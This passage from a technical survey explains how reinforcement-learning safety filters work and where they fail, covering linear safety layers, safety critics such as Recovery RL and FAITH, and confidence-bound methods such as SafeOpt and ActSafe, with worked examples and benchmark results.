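The formula doesn't account for this restriction. Suppose the signal is at 0.95, the limit is 0.90, the gain is 0.04 and the policy proposes a thrust of 0.5. The corrected thrust is −1.25, but the spaceship's engines only accept values between −1 and 1. At −1, the model still predicts a signal of 0.91, which is above the limit.

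The margin therefore has to be wide enough for the ship to stop after entering it. By the braking formula from the car example, √(2d), a margin of 0.05 with one unit of braking is enough only below a speed of about 0.32. The margins in the Spaceship tasks were wide enough, but a faster vehicle would need a wider one, and a fixed margin wide enough for full speed also blocks safe actions at low speed.

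Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to systems in which one or a few actions can restore safety. Legged robots often don't meet this condition. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) note that a slight foot scuff can lead to an unavoidable fall several steps later. They keep the short correction formula but apply it to a learned score that predicts whether the robot will stay up over a longer period. In simulations of a four-legged robot, predicting over longer periods helped with delayed failures, but the score became harder to learn and could be too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

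### Several limits at once

The formula corrects for only one limit at a time. Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one constraint is active, meaning that it restricts the solution. They argue that an agent moving among obstacles usually has a single nearest obstacle, and they saw no problems near corners in their tasks.

Corners can still cause errors in principle. Suppose both gains are 1, one wall limits the first component of the action to 0.2, and another limits the second component to 0.5. If the policy proposes (1, 1), the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.5. The layer applies only the larger correction, and the result, (0.2, 1), still exceeds the second limit.

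The formula can also go wrong when only one constraint is active at the solution. For example, a valve might affect two signals, with gains of 1 and 0.1. The first limit allows settings up to 0.2 and the second allows settings up to 0.5, so any setting that meets the first limit also meets the second. For a proposed setting of 1, the multipliers are 0.8 and 5. The layer applies the second correction, which has the larger multiplier, and sets the valve to 0.5, which breaks the first limit.

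The published proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the proposed action already meets every inactive limit. The formula is certain to be right only when the proposed action breaks a single limit and the correction does not break another.

One remedy is to combine limits. For example, the model can predict only the smaller of the distances to two walls, which turns two signals into one. Dalal and colleagues got similar results this way in their simplest task. Another remedy is to try every combination of limits that could be active. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, does this for five constraints on a three-component command. At most three independent constraints can be active at once, so there are 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 combinations, which a computer can check in parallel.

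*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) applied the linear model to three agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. It replaced the short formula with a numerical solver that handles all the constraints together. Under normal conditions, the agents never collided.

The researchers then made the task harder by starting agents in unsafe positions or disturbing them after every step. The solver encountered situations with no solution in 20.9 per cent of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7 per cent of those with disturbances. The layer could not correct the proposed actions in these situations.

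A softer version of the problem let the solver exceed a limit for a very large penalty, so it always returned an answer. With either unsafe starts or disturbances, this version cut collisions during training to about 2 per cent of the number without a filter. The strict version cut them to only 16 per cent with unsafe starts and 58 per cent with disturbances.

The softer layer did not reduce the agents' reward in the tests with disturbances. With unsafe starts, however, agents averaged −136 with the softer layer, −84 with the strict layer and −94 without a filter. Agents with the softer layer collided least, and collisions reduce the score, so their lower average suggests that the corrections kept them away from their targets for longer.

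### Better predictions but worse corrections

Dalal and colleagues found that a more accurate model could make a worse safety layer. In one version of the training data, the agent picked a new random action at every step. In the other, it picked one random action at the start of each episode and repeated it until the end. The network trained on the second version had a lower prediction error but produced a less effective safety layer.

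The researchers conclude that the variety of the actions matters more than the prediction error, but they don't explain the result in detail. Momentum is a likely reason, at least in Spaceship. If a ship fires the same engine throughout an episode, it builds up speed in the direction of the thrust. The network can then predict the next position well by attributing the drift to the current action, although most of the drift comes from earlier actions.

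A network trained this way would overestimate the one-step effect of a change in thrust. The layer would then correct too many safe actions before the limit. It would also use too little reverse thrust beyond the limit, because the formula divides the required change by the overestimated gain.

Error on held-out data, the usual check of a model, can't detect this problem if those data come from the same repetitive behaviour. A filter has to predict what would happen if the agent took a different action in the same state, and only varied actions provide that information. Poorly varied data have caused similar problems in later filters for quadrotors and simulated walkers.

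### How the layer performed in later tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the linear layer in six simulated tasks with five seeds each. The table gives the share of steps in which the agent broke its limit, in tests after training and over all of training.

| Task | After training, no filter | After training, safety layer | During training, no filter | During training, safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
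| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% | 62.6% | 8.0% |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4% | 18.8% | 42.2% | 39.4% |
| Moving past hazards to a goal | 5.4% | 5.2% | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6% | 6.3% | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |

The layer reduced violations in most cases but never brought them close to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in the linear model and to the fact that it predicts only one step ahead.

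Their test also removed much of what the method relies on. Instead of a continuous signal such as distance, the layer received only a 1 for an unsafe step and a 0 for a safe one. This signal stays at 0 until an accident happens, so it doesn't show that the agent is getting closer to one. The researchers chose it to avoid designing a signal for each task. They also trained the model alongside the policy, with no corrections during the first part of training. The results are therefore better evidence of how the layer performs without good signals or earlier records than of how it performs in the setting it was designed for.

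*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows more clearly how much the layer can reduce reward. The figures below come from a task in which simulated robots travel to a series of goals while avoiding eight fixed hazards. Reward and cost are totals per episode at the end of training, and a lower cost means fewer or shorter violations.

| Robot | Reward, no filter | Reward, safety layer | Cost, no filter | Cost, safety layer |
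|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 26.2 | 19.1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Swimmer with 2 joint torques | 31.5 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Arm with 3 joint torques | 19.9 | 4.2 | 23.9 | 0.5 |
| Walker with 10 joint torques | 56.7 | 40.0 | 9.8 | 12.7 |

The layer almost eliminated the arm's violations, but the arm lost 79 per cent of its reward. The walker lost 29 per cent of its reward, and its cost rose by 30 per cent. *GUARD* also reports good safety results for a drone and a large increase in violations for a four-legged robot, whose movements are too complex for a linear model. These results are averages over only two seeds, so small differences mean little.

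Some loss of reward is unavoidable when hazards block the shortest route, but another method in the benchmark shows that the layer lost more than it had to. This method penalises violations and raises the penalty while the agent exceeds its limit. With the swimmer, its cost was 4.3, about the same as the layer's, and its reward was 19.6, more than twice the layer's. With the point robot, it had a lower cost and a higher reward. The layer's extra loss may come from false positives or from its effect on learning, but these figures can't separate the two.

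The penalty method also had a lower or nearly equal rate of violations over all of training for all four robots. This seems to contradict the original experiments, but the benchmark's agents had no earlier records, so they trained without any filter for the first third of the time to collect data for the safety layer. The layer's main advantage over penalties is that it protects the agent from the start, which requires having such data in advance.

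Other filters also do worse on complex machines. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) tested two filters that override unsafe actions directly. They worked well for balancing a pole and controlling blood glucose, but much less well for a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. Neither filter used the linear model, so its poor approximation of curved effects is probably only part of the difficulty.

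A newer safety layer for drones, described in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), still changed about two fifths of the accelerations that the trained policy proposed. Some of these changes may have been unnecessary, because an acceleration outside the approved set does not always lead to a collision. When the researchers added the layer only after training, it stopped one drone before a narrow bend. The drone's sensor readings then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero.

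Penalties are still common in heating and cooling control, the kind of application that motivated Dalal and colleagues. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, lists projection layers among the proposed ways to enforce limits more strictly. It cites a power-grid application in which the largest remaining voltage violation was about 1 per cent of the nominal value, small enough for normal operation. The review concludes that such a layer still needs a fallback when the corrected action is unsafe.

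## Safety critics: blocking actions by their estimated risk of later failure

A safety critic estimates the risk that an action will lead to a failure at any later time, and the filter blocks the action if this estimate exceeds its threshold. The safety layer, by contrast, uses a one-step model, so it cannot detect a mistake that leads to an accident many steps later, such as a robot driving onto an icy ramp where it may be unable to stop.

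### How a critic estimates later failure

Let c be 1 if a state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose a run ends at its first failure. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, the risk is the expected discounted chance of failure:

Q(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c₀ refers to the current state, c₁ to the next, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later failures count for less. If γ is 1, Q is the probability that the run will end in failure.

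Measuring Q directly would take many complete runs for every action. The critic is a neural network that learns from single steps instead, using a recursive form of the same equation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected Q(s′, a′)

In this equation, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. If the current state is a failure, the risk is 1. Otherwise, it is the discounted risk at the next step. For each recorded step, the training program calculates the right-hand side using the critic's current estimate of Q(s′, a′). It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between this value and Q(s, a).

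Take the robot at the icy ramp, with γ = 0.9. In state A, it drives onto the ramp and reaches state B. There its policy brakes. Half the time the robot stops safely, and half the time it slides to the edge, state C. From C it always falls, which is state D. Working backwards gives the following risks:

- D is a failure, so its risk is 1.
- In C, the risk is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Braking in B has a risk of 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405.
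- Driving onto the ramp in A has a risk of 0.9 × 0.405 = 0.3645.

The true probability of a fall is 0.5, and discounting it over three steps gives 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the filter keeps the robot off the ramp. A one-step model would let it drive on, because B is not a failure.

A critic that starts with estimates of zero needs more than one update to reach these values. The first fall raises only the estimate for C. The estimate for B can rise next, followed by the estimate for A. Training programs replay stored steps many times, so one accident can eventually raise the estimated risk of the decision that caused it.

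### Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a critic to switch between two policies. The task policy learns to maximise reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with the lowest estimated risk. Before the agent starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded data that include failures. The method then repeats these steps:

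1. The task policy proposes an action, and the critic estimates its risk.
2. If the risk is at or below the threshold, the robot carries out the proposal. If it is above, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
3. The program stores the result twice. The task policy's record contains the action it proposed, even if the robot did something else. The critic's record contains the action the robot carried out.
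4. The two policies and the critic train on their records.

Storing the proposed action lets the task policy learn what happens when it proposes a risky one. When the researchers instead stored the action executed after filtering, the agent rarely completed its task.

The discount and the threshold determine how far ahead the filter reacts. A failure that is certain to occur in k steps has a risk of γᵏ. In the simplest navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. The filter blocks an action that is certain to lead to a collision in five steps, which has a risk of 0.33, but allows one that is certain to lead to a collision in six, which has a risk of 0.26. It also allows an action with a 37 per cent chance of an immediate collision and no later risk, because 0.37 × 0.8 is just under 0.3.

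A higher discount would give earlier warning but also more false positives. The researchers plotted the critic's estimates around obstacles and found that they rose more gradually as the discount increased. At the highest discount, high estimates spread so widely that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

They tested the method in six simulated tasks. In four of them, the agent steers past obstacles or through a maze, in one task using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper must lift a block without toppling its neighbours, in one case while another arm moves through the workspace. They also trained a surgical robot to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles, again using images.

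They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the physical robot, where they ran each method three times.

A ratio like this can reward excessive caution. An agent with 90 successes and 9 violations scores 9.1, while one with 40 successes and 1 violation scores 20.5. Excessive caution did not explain Recovery RL's scores in most of the tasks, because it succeeded about as often as the next best method or more often. It had fewer successes only in the block task with the moving arm.

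Thananjeyan and colleagues also varied the threshold in the simpler block task. Over a range of values, violations stayed fairly low and the agent kept succeeding, while penalty-based methods were more sensitive to the size of the penalty. The low discount factor is a likely reason. At a discount factor of 0.75, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 shortens the warning before an inevitable failure only from four steps to three.

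The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the simpler block task, at least 95 per cent happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, no violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had failed to flag the danger in all of them.

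### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to reduce misses by training the critic to overestimate risk. They add a term to its training loss:

loss = α × (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The last part is the ordinary training loss. The added part lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions the current policy would choose in the same states. The weight α sets how strong this effect is.

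We can see what the term does by imagining a critic with a separate entry for every action. Let π be the probability that the policy picks an action in some state, and β the share of recorded actions in that state that match it. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives:

Q = target + α × (π/β − 1)

The experiments used α = 0.5. If an action makes up 10 per cent of the record and the policy picks it 15 per cent of the time, its estimated risk rises by 0.25. If the policy picks it 5 per cent of the time, the estimate falls by 0.25. Averaged over the policy's choices, the change is never negative, so the critic overestimates the policy's overall risk, though it can still underestimate the risk of an individual action.

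This method has no recovery policy. The filter draws an action from the task policy and accepts it if its estimated risk is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If every draw fails, it uses the least risky of them. The threshold depends on the agent's recent record:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − recent failure rate)

With a discount of 0.99, an allowed rate of 3 per cent and a recent rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the agent has recently failed more often than allowed, the threshold is negative, and the filter has to fall back on the least risky sampled action.

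Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × m/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the allowed failure rate, ζ is the error from measuring the recent rate on a limited sample, and Δ is the average overestimate of risk. The last term accounts for the change in the policy: δ caps how much one update can change it, and m is the largest average difference in risk between the new policy's actions and the old policy's in any state. Overestimating risk therefore lowers the limit, and large policy updates raise it.

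The limit is much weaker in practice than it looks. The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and the paper's worst-case value for m is 2, which makes the last term about 2,800, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Cancelling that term would take an average overestimate of 28, but the critic's estimates are capped at 1. The limit is informative only if each update changes the risk very little.

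### Why failures continued at an allowed rate of zero

The researchers tested the method in five simulated tasks with four random seeds each. A point robot and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or moving it out of bounds, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method reduced failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe methods, and its task reward was similar or better.

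They also varied the allowed failure rate. Lowering it reduced failures in every task, but the agent's reward rose more slowly. Even with the rate set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training.

This is partly because the critic, like an agent trained with penalties, needs a few failures to learn from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mainly blame the critic's inaccuracy early in training.

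At an allowed rate of zero, the formula always sets the threshold at zero or below, so an action passes only if the critic estimates that it has no risk at all. The filter therefore usually falls back on the action that the critic ranks least risky out of 100 draws. That action may still be dangerous if the ranking is wrong or if all 100 actions are dangerous. Removing the limit on draws would not help, because the agent would then stop acting whenever the critic overestimated the risk of every action.

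This may also explain why values of α from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same results. Overestimating the risk of all actions makes more of them fail the threshold, but it does not change which of the 100 has the lowest estimated risk.

In the car task, the researchers gave the critic prior data consisting of 1,000 recorded steps, each labeled for whether the car was in a trap. This significantly reduced failures during training, including the early ones, although someone had to produce the labels.

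### Why needless refusals can last

A critic learns from the actions the agent carries out, so its false positives are harder to correct than its misses. Suppose it gives the icy ramp a risk of 0.1. The filter lets the robot drive on, the robot eventually falls, and the fall raises the estimate. Now suppose the critic gives a perfectly safe dry ramp a risk of 0.4. The filter blocks the robot every time, so the critic never gets the data from a safe trip that would lower the estimate.

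The conservative loss can make this worse. It raises the estimated risk most for actions that the policy favours but the record lacks, and a refused action does not enter the record. The policy also learns to avoid actions with high estimated risk, so it will eventually stop proposing the dry ramp. The filter then refuses fewer actions, but the robot still cannot use the ramp. A fall in refusals can therefore mean that the agent has stopped proposing a safe action.

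Neither of the 2020 papers measures how many refused actions were safe, but their experiments show how three things can soften the problem.

Recorded data can include actions that the filter would have refused. In the simpler block task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps were failures, so the critic had many examples of harmless movement. A set of 1,000 steps also worked well, but performance dropped sharply with fewer. Leaving out the recorded data hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and recovery policy after training them on it. The critic apparently learned most of what it needed before the task began, so gaps in the recorded data matter. In the navigation tasks, the researchers collected data by repeatedly driving the agent into the nearest obstacle. These data show how collisions happen but probably contain few examples of passing close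 to a wall safely.

Generalisation helps because a neural network tends to give similar actions similar estimates. Suppose a robot can safely drive at any speed up to 1, but the critic's estimate crosses the threshold at 0.7. The robot drives at 0.69 without an accident, so the estimate falls at that speed and at slightly higher speeds. The boundary can move outwards without the filter ever allowing an action with an estimate above the threshold. This works only for false positives close to actions that the filter allows. If the safe action is to drive through a narrow gap between two obstacles, the actions on either side are dangerous, and each accident there can raise the estimate for the gap.

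When the filter blocks the task policy's action, the recovery policy acts instead. The resulting data can show that the earlier action leading to that state was safe, but not that the blocked action was, because the robot did something more cautious. If the recovery policy learns to stop on the icy ramp every time, the risk in state B falls to zero. The critic can then lower its risk estimate for driving onto the ramp, provided it has a stored example of that step. The robot still has to reach the ramp to collect evidence that the recovery policy can stop it there.

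### FAITH: predicting the worst harm

The critics of 2020 estimate risk under the current policy, so a poor policy can make a harmless action look dangerous. Suppose the robot on the icy ramp could always stop by steering into gravel, but its policy still brakes. The critic gives the ramp a risk of 0.3645 because of a mistake the policy makes later. The critic of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, assumes the best later actions instead:

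Q(s, a) = the larger of h(s) and the lowest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

The function h measures harm in the current state, such as how far a robot's arm reaches into a space reserved for a person. It is positive when the state is unsafe and negative when the state is safe by some margin. Q is therefore the worst harm that will occur if the robot acts as safely as it can after action a. With a suitable measure of harm, driving onto the ramp would count as safe because the robot could steer into the gravel. In practice, the method uses a discounted version of this equation. A second network, the backup policy, searches for the action with the lowest harm.

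The filter is another network, which adds a correction to each proposed action. Its training loss is:

(size of the correction)² + λ × (predicted harm above the limit)

The first part keeps the corrections small, and the second becomes more important as λ grows during training. If no action is safe, the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. The task policy trains with the filter in place and receives only the task reward.

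Zhang and colleagues measured how much reward is lost by blocking safe actions in a simple problem with a known best solution. A point on a line must stay between −1 and 1, while the reward draws it towards positions outside that range. From starting positions where it was possible to stay safe, the best controller earned −219.37 and FAITH earned −220.64, and both stayed safe in every test. FAITH's result was only 0.6 per cent worse, so any safe actions it wrongly blocked can have reduced its reward only slightly.

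They then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep out of protected areas while following a walking command. In the harder task, each run began with a push to the robot. The table compares FAITH with a filter that uses a simplified model of the robot, at its most cautious setting.

| | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
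| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simplified-model filter | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In ordinary walking, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return, and the cautious simplified filter kept 86 per cent. Loosening the simplified filter nearly closed this gap: its return was 2,362, and 99.71 per cent of runs were safe.

After a push, FAITH lost 35 per cent of the return and the simplified filter lost 6 per cent, yet FAITH had only about 38 more safe runs out of 4,096. Some of this loss is intentional, because the task counts entering a protected area as unsafe but not falling over. FAITH therefore lets the robot fall away from a person when keeping its balance would bring it too close. In runs where every method entered a protected area, the robot went in the shortest distance on average with FAITH, at 0.153 metres compared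 with 0.172 for the cautious simplified filter.

FAITH sometimes runs the backup policy during training to give the critic more data. Without these runs, the average share of safe tests in the point problem fell from 100 to 84 per cent, with large differences between seeds, but the return hardly changed. The extra data therefore seem to have done more to stop the critic from missing unsafe actions than to stop it from blocking safe ones.

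These safety rates apply to finished controllers. The filter makes almost no corrections at the start of training, and the weight on safety increases only gradually. Early on, the agent can therefore try many actions that the finished filter would block, which lets the critic correct false positives. This also causes accidents during training, which are acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

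### Dyna-style safety augmentation: enlarging the trusted region

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) run the dangerous trials in a learned model of the environment. Seven neural networks learn from recorded data to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, there is probably too little data to trust the model. The researchers train a filter entirely on simulated runs in this model, and they count leaving the region where the model is trusted as a failure, just like a fall.

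Like the safety layer, this filter projects unsafe actions onto a straight boundary, but it learns the boundary from long simulated runs, so it can account for failures many steps later. It receives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays safe and within the trusted region, and a penalty of 100 for leaving.

Those rewards alone would allow a filter that blocks almost every action, so the training objective also penalises boundaries that exclude many actions. When the researchers removed this penalty, the filter still prevented failures in a pole-balancing task, but the agent earned less reward. They also start many simulated runs from states in which the agent has earned high rewards, because blocking safe actions there reduces its reward the most.

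The agent then practises in the real environment with the filter on. The new data improve the model, the trusted region grows, and the next filter can allow more actions. Nearby experience can make the model reliable enough to simulate a blocked action, so a false positive caused by missing data can disappear without the agent trying that action.

In the tests, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a point near the end of its track, and a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. The filtered method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods, and no seed had more than one failure on the cart. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart and about equal to the highest on the walker. A similar model-based method without a filter consistently had a higher return on both tasks, so safety still reduced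 performance.

The method needs a lot of data before it can provide this protection. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, using controllers that kept the machines roughly stable and adding random disturbances. No filter was active during data collection, and the failure counts exclude this stage. The comparison is fair because the other methods had the same number of steps before counting began. However, a real walking robot would have to take those 4 million steps without the filter's protection.

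The trusted region is also smaller than it needs to be. In tests on the cart, the model was accurate everywhere inside the region, but it was also accurate in a considerably larger area outside it. The filter therefore refused some actions even though the model's predictions for them were accurate. On the cart, the region grew enough over successive rounds for the agent to reach a goal well outside the original data. On the walker, the return soon levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of enlarging the region when a state has 17 components. They suggest choosing some actions specifically to reduce the model's uncertainty.

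## Confidence bounds: refusing untested actions until data clears them

A filter can be designed to refuse almost every untested action at first and accept more as data show them to be safe. Most of its early refusals are false positives, but they are meant to be temporary. A safety critic can keep refusing a safe action indefinitely because the agent never tries it. Filters with confidence bounds avoid some of these lasting refusals by having the agent test accepted actions whose results can show that nearby actions are safe.

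### A prediction with an error band

These filters usually rely on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each action x a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the uncertainty of that prediction. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the results of two actions are related. With most kernels, the model predicts similar results for nearby actions, so testing one action also reduces the uncertainty about those near it.

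Suppose every action's safety value has a standard deviation of 1 before any test, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a common kernel, the correlation between two actions at distance r is k = exp(−r²/2). After one test, the uncertainty at distance r is:

σ² = 1 − k² / (1 + 0.1²)

The standard deviation is then 0.10 at the tested action, 0.48 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.80 at a distance of 1. The filter multiplies the standard deviation by a number b to get an error band, μ(x) ± bσ(x), whose lower edge is the worst plausible safety value.

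### The SafeOpt rule

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which searches a finite set of actions for the best one without testing any whose safety value is below a limit. In this setting, an action has no effect on later ones. In robotics, one "action" is often a controller's settings for a whole run. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune such settings, starting from ones known to be safe.

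The designer supplies at least one safe action and L, the steepest slope that the safety function could have. SafeOpt accepts a new action x′ if it can find an accepted action x for which:

(lower edge of the band at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ limit

The left side is the lowest safety value that x′ could have if the band and the slope are right.

SafeOpt then tests the most uncertain action from two groups of accepted actions. The first group contains actions that could still turn out to be the best. The second contains actions near the edge of the accepted set that would clear a new action if their true value were at the top of the band.

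Deliberately testing actions at the edge of the accepted set can lead to better solutions. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that always tested the accepted action with the highest plausible value. On 100 random functions, the variant found worse solutions on average. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-value actions at the edge that would have led to better ones. The researchers also tested the methods on data from 126 electrode configurations for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats. Both methods safely explored a large part of the configurations they could reach, while a method with no safety rule soon chose an unsafe one.

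### How the accepted set grows

Suppose action x has a true safety of 1 − 0.5x, and safety must not fall below 0, so actions up to 2 are safe. The designer doesn't know this and assumes the slope is never steeper than 2. The filter starts at x = 0 and can measure the safety of any action it accepts to within 0.1.

| Tested action | True safety | Worst plausible safety | New edge of the accepted set |
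|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 + 0.90/2 = 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.45 + 0.68/2 = 0.79 |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.79 + 0.51/2 = 1.04 |

Each test at the edge moves the edge a quarter of the remaining distance to 1.8. At 1.8, the true safety is 0.1 and the worst plausible safety is 0, so the filter can't accept any action beyond it.

Assuming a slope steeper than the true one only slows the expansion. If the designer had assumed the true slope of 0.5, the first test would have cleared every action up to 1.8. With an assumed slope of 2, the edge takes 11 expansions to get within 0.1 of 1.8, and with a slope of 5 it takes 28. Assuming too gentle a slope is dangerous because, with a slope of 0.25, the first test would clear actions up to 3.6.

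Because of the error band, the filter will always refuse the safe actions between 1.8 and 2, a tenth of the safe range. Halving the band would halve the width of this strip, but SafeOpt's proof would then require at least four times as many tests. The strip's width is the error divided by the true slope near the limit. If safety fell by only 0.1 per unit, the same ±0.1 band would remove a strip of width 1, so the filter refuses the most safe actions where danger increases gradually.

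The assumed slope can also permanently block safe actions if the actions lie on a grid, as they do in SafeOpt. With a spacing of 0.1, the accepted set in this example stops growing at 1.5, because the worst plausible safety there is 0.15, which allows a step of only 0.075. A finer grid would help, but it is practical only for actions with few components.

### When the error band is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the band contains the true function everywhere and at all times, with high probability. Sui and colleagues give a formula for a wide enough multiplier:

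b² = 2B + 300γ × (log(t/δ))³

Here t is the current test's number, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γ measures how much the tests could reveal about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's squared norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel suggests. At the tenth test, with δ = 0.05 and both B and γ equal to 1, b is about 211. A band of 211 standard deviations on each side would usually stop exploration. In the worked example, even a band of ±1 standard deviation would leave only the starting action allowed.

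Researchers who use SafeOpt have therefore usually picked a fixed multiplier, such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tested a multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy data for each. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function for 27 per cent of the data sets. The paper also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, with a correct limit on the function's slope, and SafeOpt tested at least one unsafe action in 2,862 of those runs.

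Newer formulas give much narrower bands, often not much wider than the fixed multipliers, but they still require a limit on the norm, which engineers can rarely work out from what they know about a machine. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoSBO, a method whose safety depends only on a known steepest slope and a known maximum measurement error. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose promising tests, but a wrong band can only waste tests, not make them unsafe.

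The slope is easier to interpret than the norm because it measures how fast safety can change. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests getting the slope from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it from experiments on the real machine is circular, because those experiments must already be safe.

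Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows any noise the designer can simulate, but still assumes a known norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from samples. But in safe exploration, early samples come only from the accepted set, so they may not reveal a sharp change outside it. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes the usual bands as often conservative and a slope limit as hard to determine in practice.

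### ActSafe: clearing whole policies

SafeOpt suits controllers with a few settings, but the image-based policies in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) have 750,000 parameters. ActSafe learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, rather than learning each policy's safety separately. It then uses this model to predict how safe any policy would be, including ones the agent has never run.

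The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, with an error band around the prediction. Every function that stays within the band is a plausible version of the environment. For each policy, ActSafe takes the highest expected total cost in any plausible version. It accepts a new policy π if it can find an accepted policy π′ for which:

(worst plausible cost of π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ cost budget

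D is an upper limit on how much the costs of the two policies can differ. It does the same job as slope times distance in SafeOpt.

This limit is extremely cautious over many steps. Suppose a run has 100 steps that each cost at most 1, the environment's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both the environment and the cost have a steepest slope of 1. If two policies' actions differ by only 0.001 at every step, D is about 100, as much as any run could cost, so the rule would never clear one policy from the other. In practice, As and colleagues instead check directly that each policy's own worst plausible cost is within the budget, because it is hard to keep track of the accepted policies and plausible environments when states and actions are continuous.

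ActSafe then chooses the accepted policy whose run could be most informative:

maximise the expected sum of σ(state, action) over the run, across accepted policies and plausible environments

This choice is optimistic because it uses whichever plausible environment leads the policy through the most uncertain states. The optimism can waste a run, but it doesn't weaken the safety check, which uses the worst plausible environment. ActSafe ignores the task reward during this stage. Once the accepted set is large enough, it switches to the accepted policy with the highest predicted reward.

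The guarantee requires the following conditions:

- At least one starting policy is safe.
- The environment and the cost function have limited slopes, and the policies are continuous.
- The random noise follows a normal distribution.
- The environment fits the chosen kernel, with a limit on its norm.

If they hold, then with high probability every policy run during learning has an expected cost within the budget. The final policy is also nearly as good as the best one that ActSafe could reach by expanding from its starting set. The number of episodes the proof requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

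### What ActSafe's caution cost in the experiments

The experiments with Gaussian processes used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum without exceeding a speed limit and swinging up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan the swing-up. ActSafe stayed within the limits during exploration. A version that used only the average prediction, without the error band, broke them, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety rule. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than both, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

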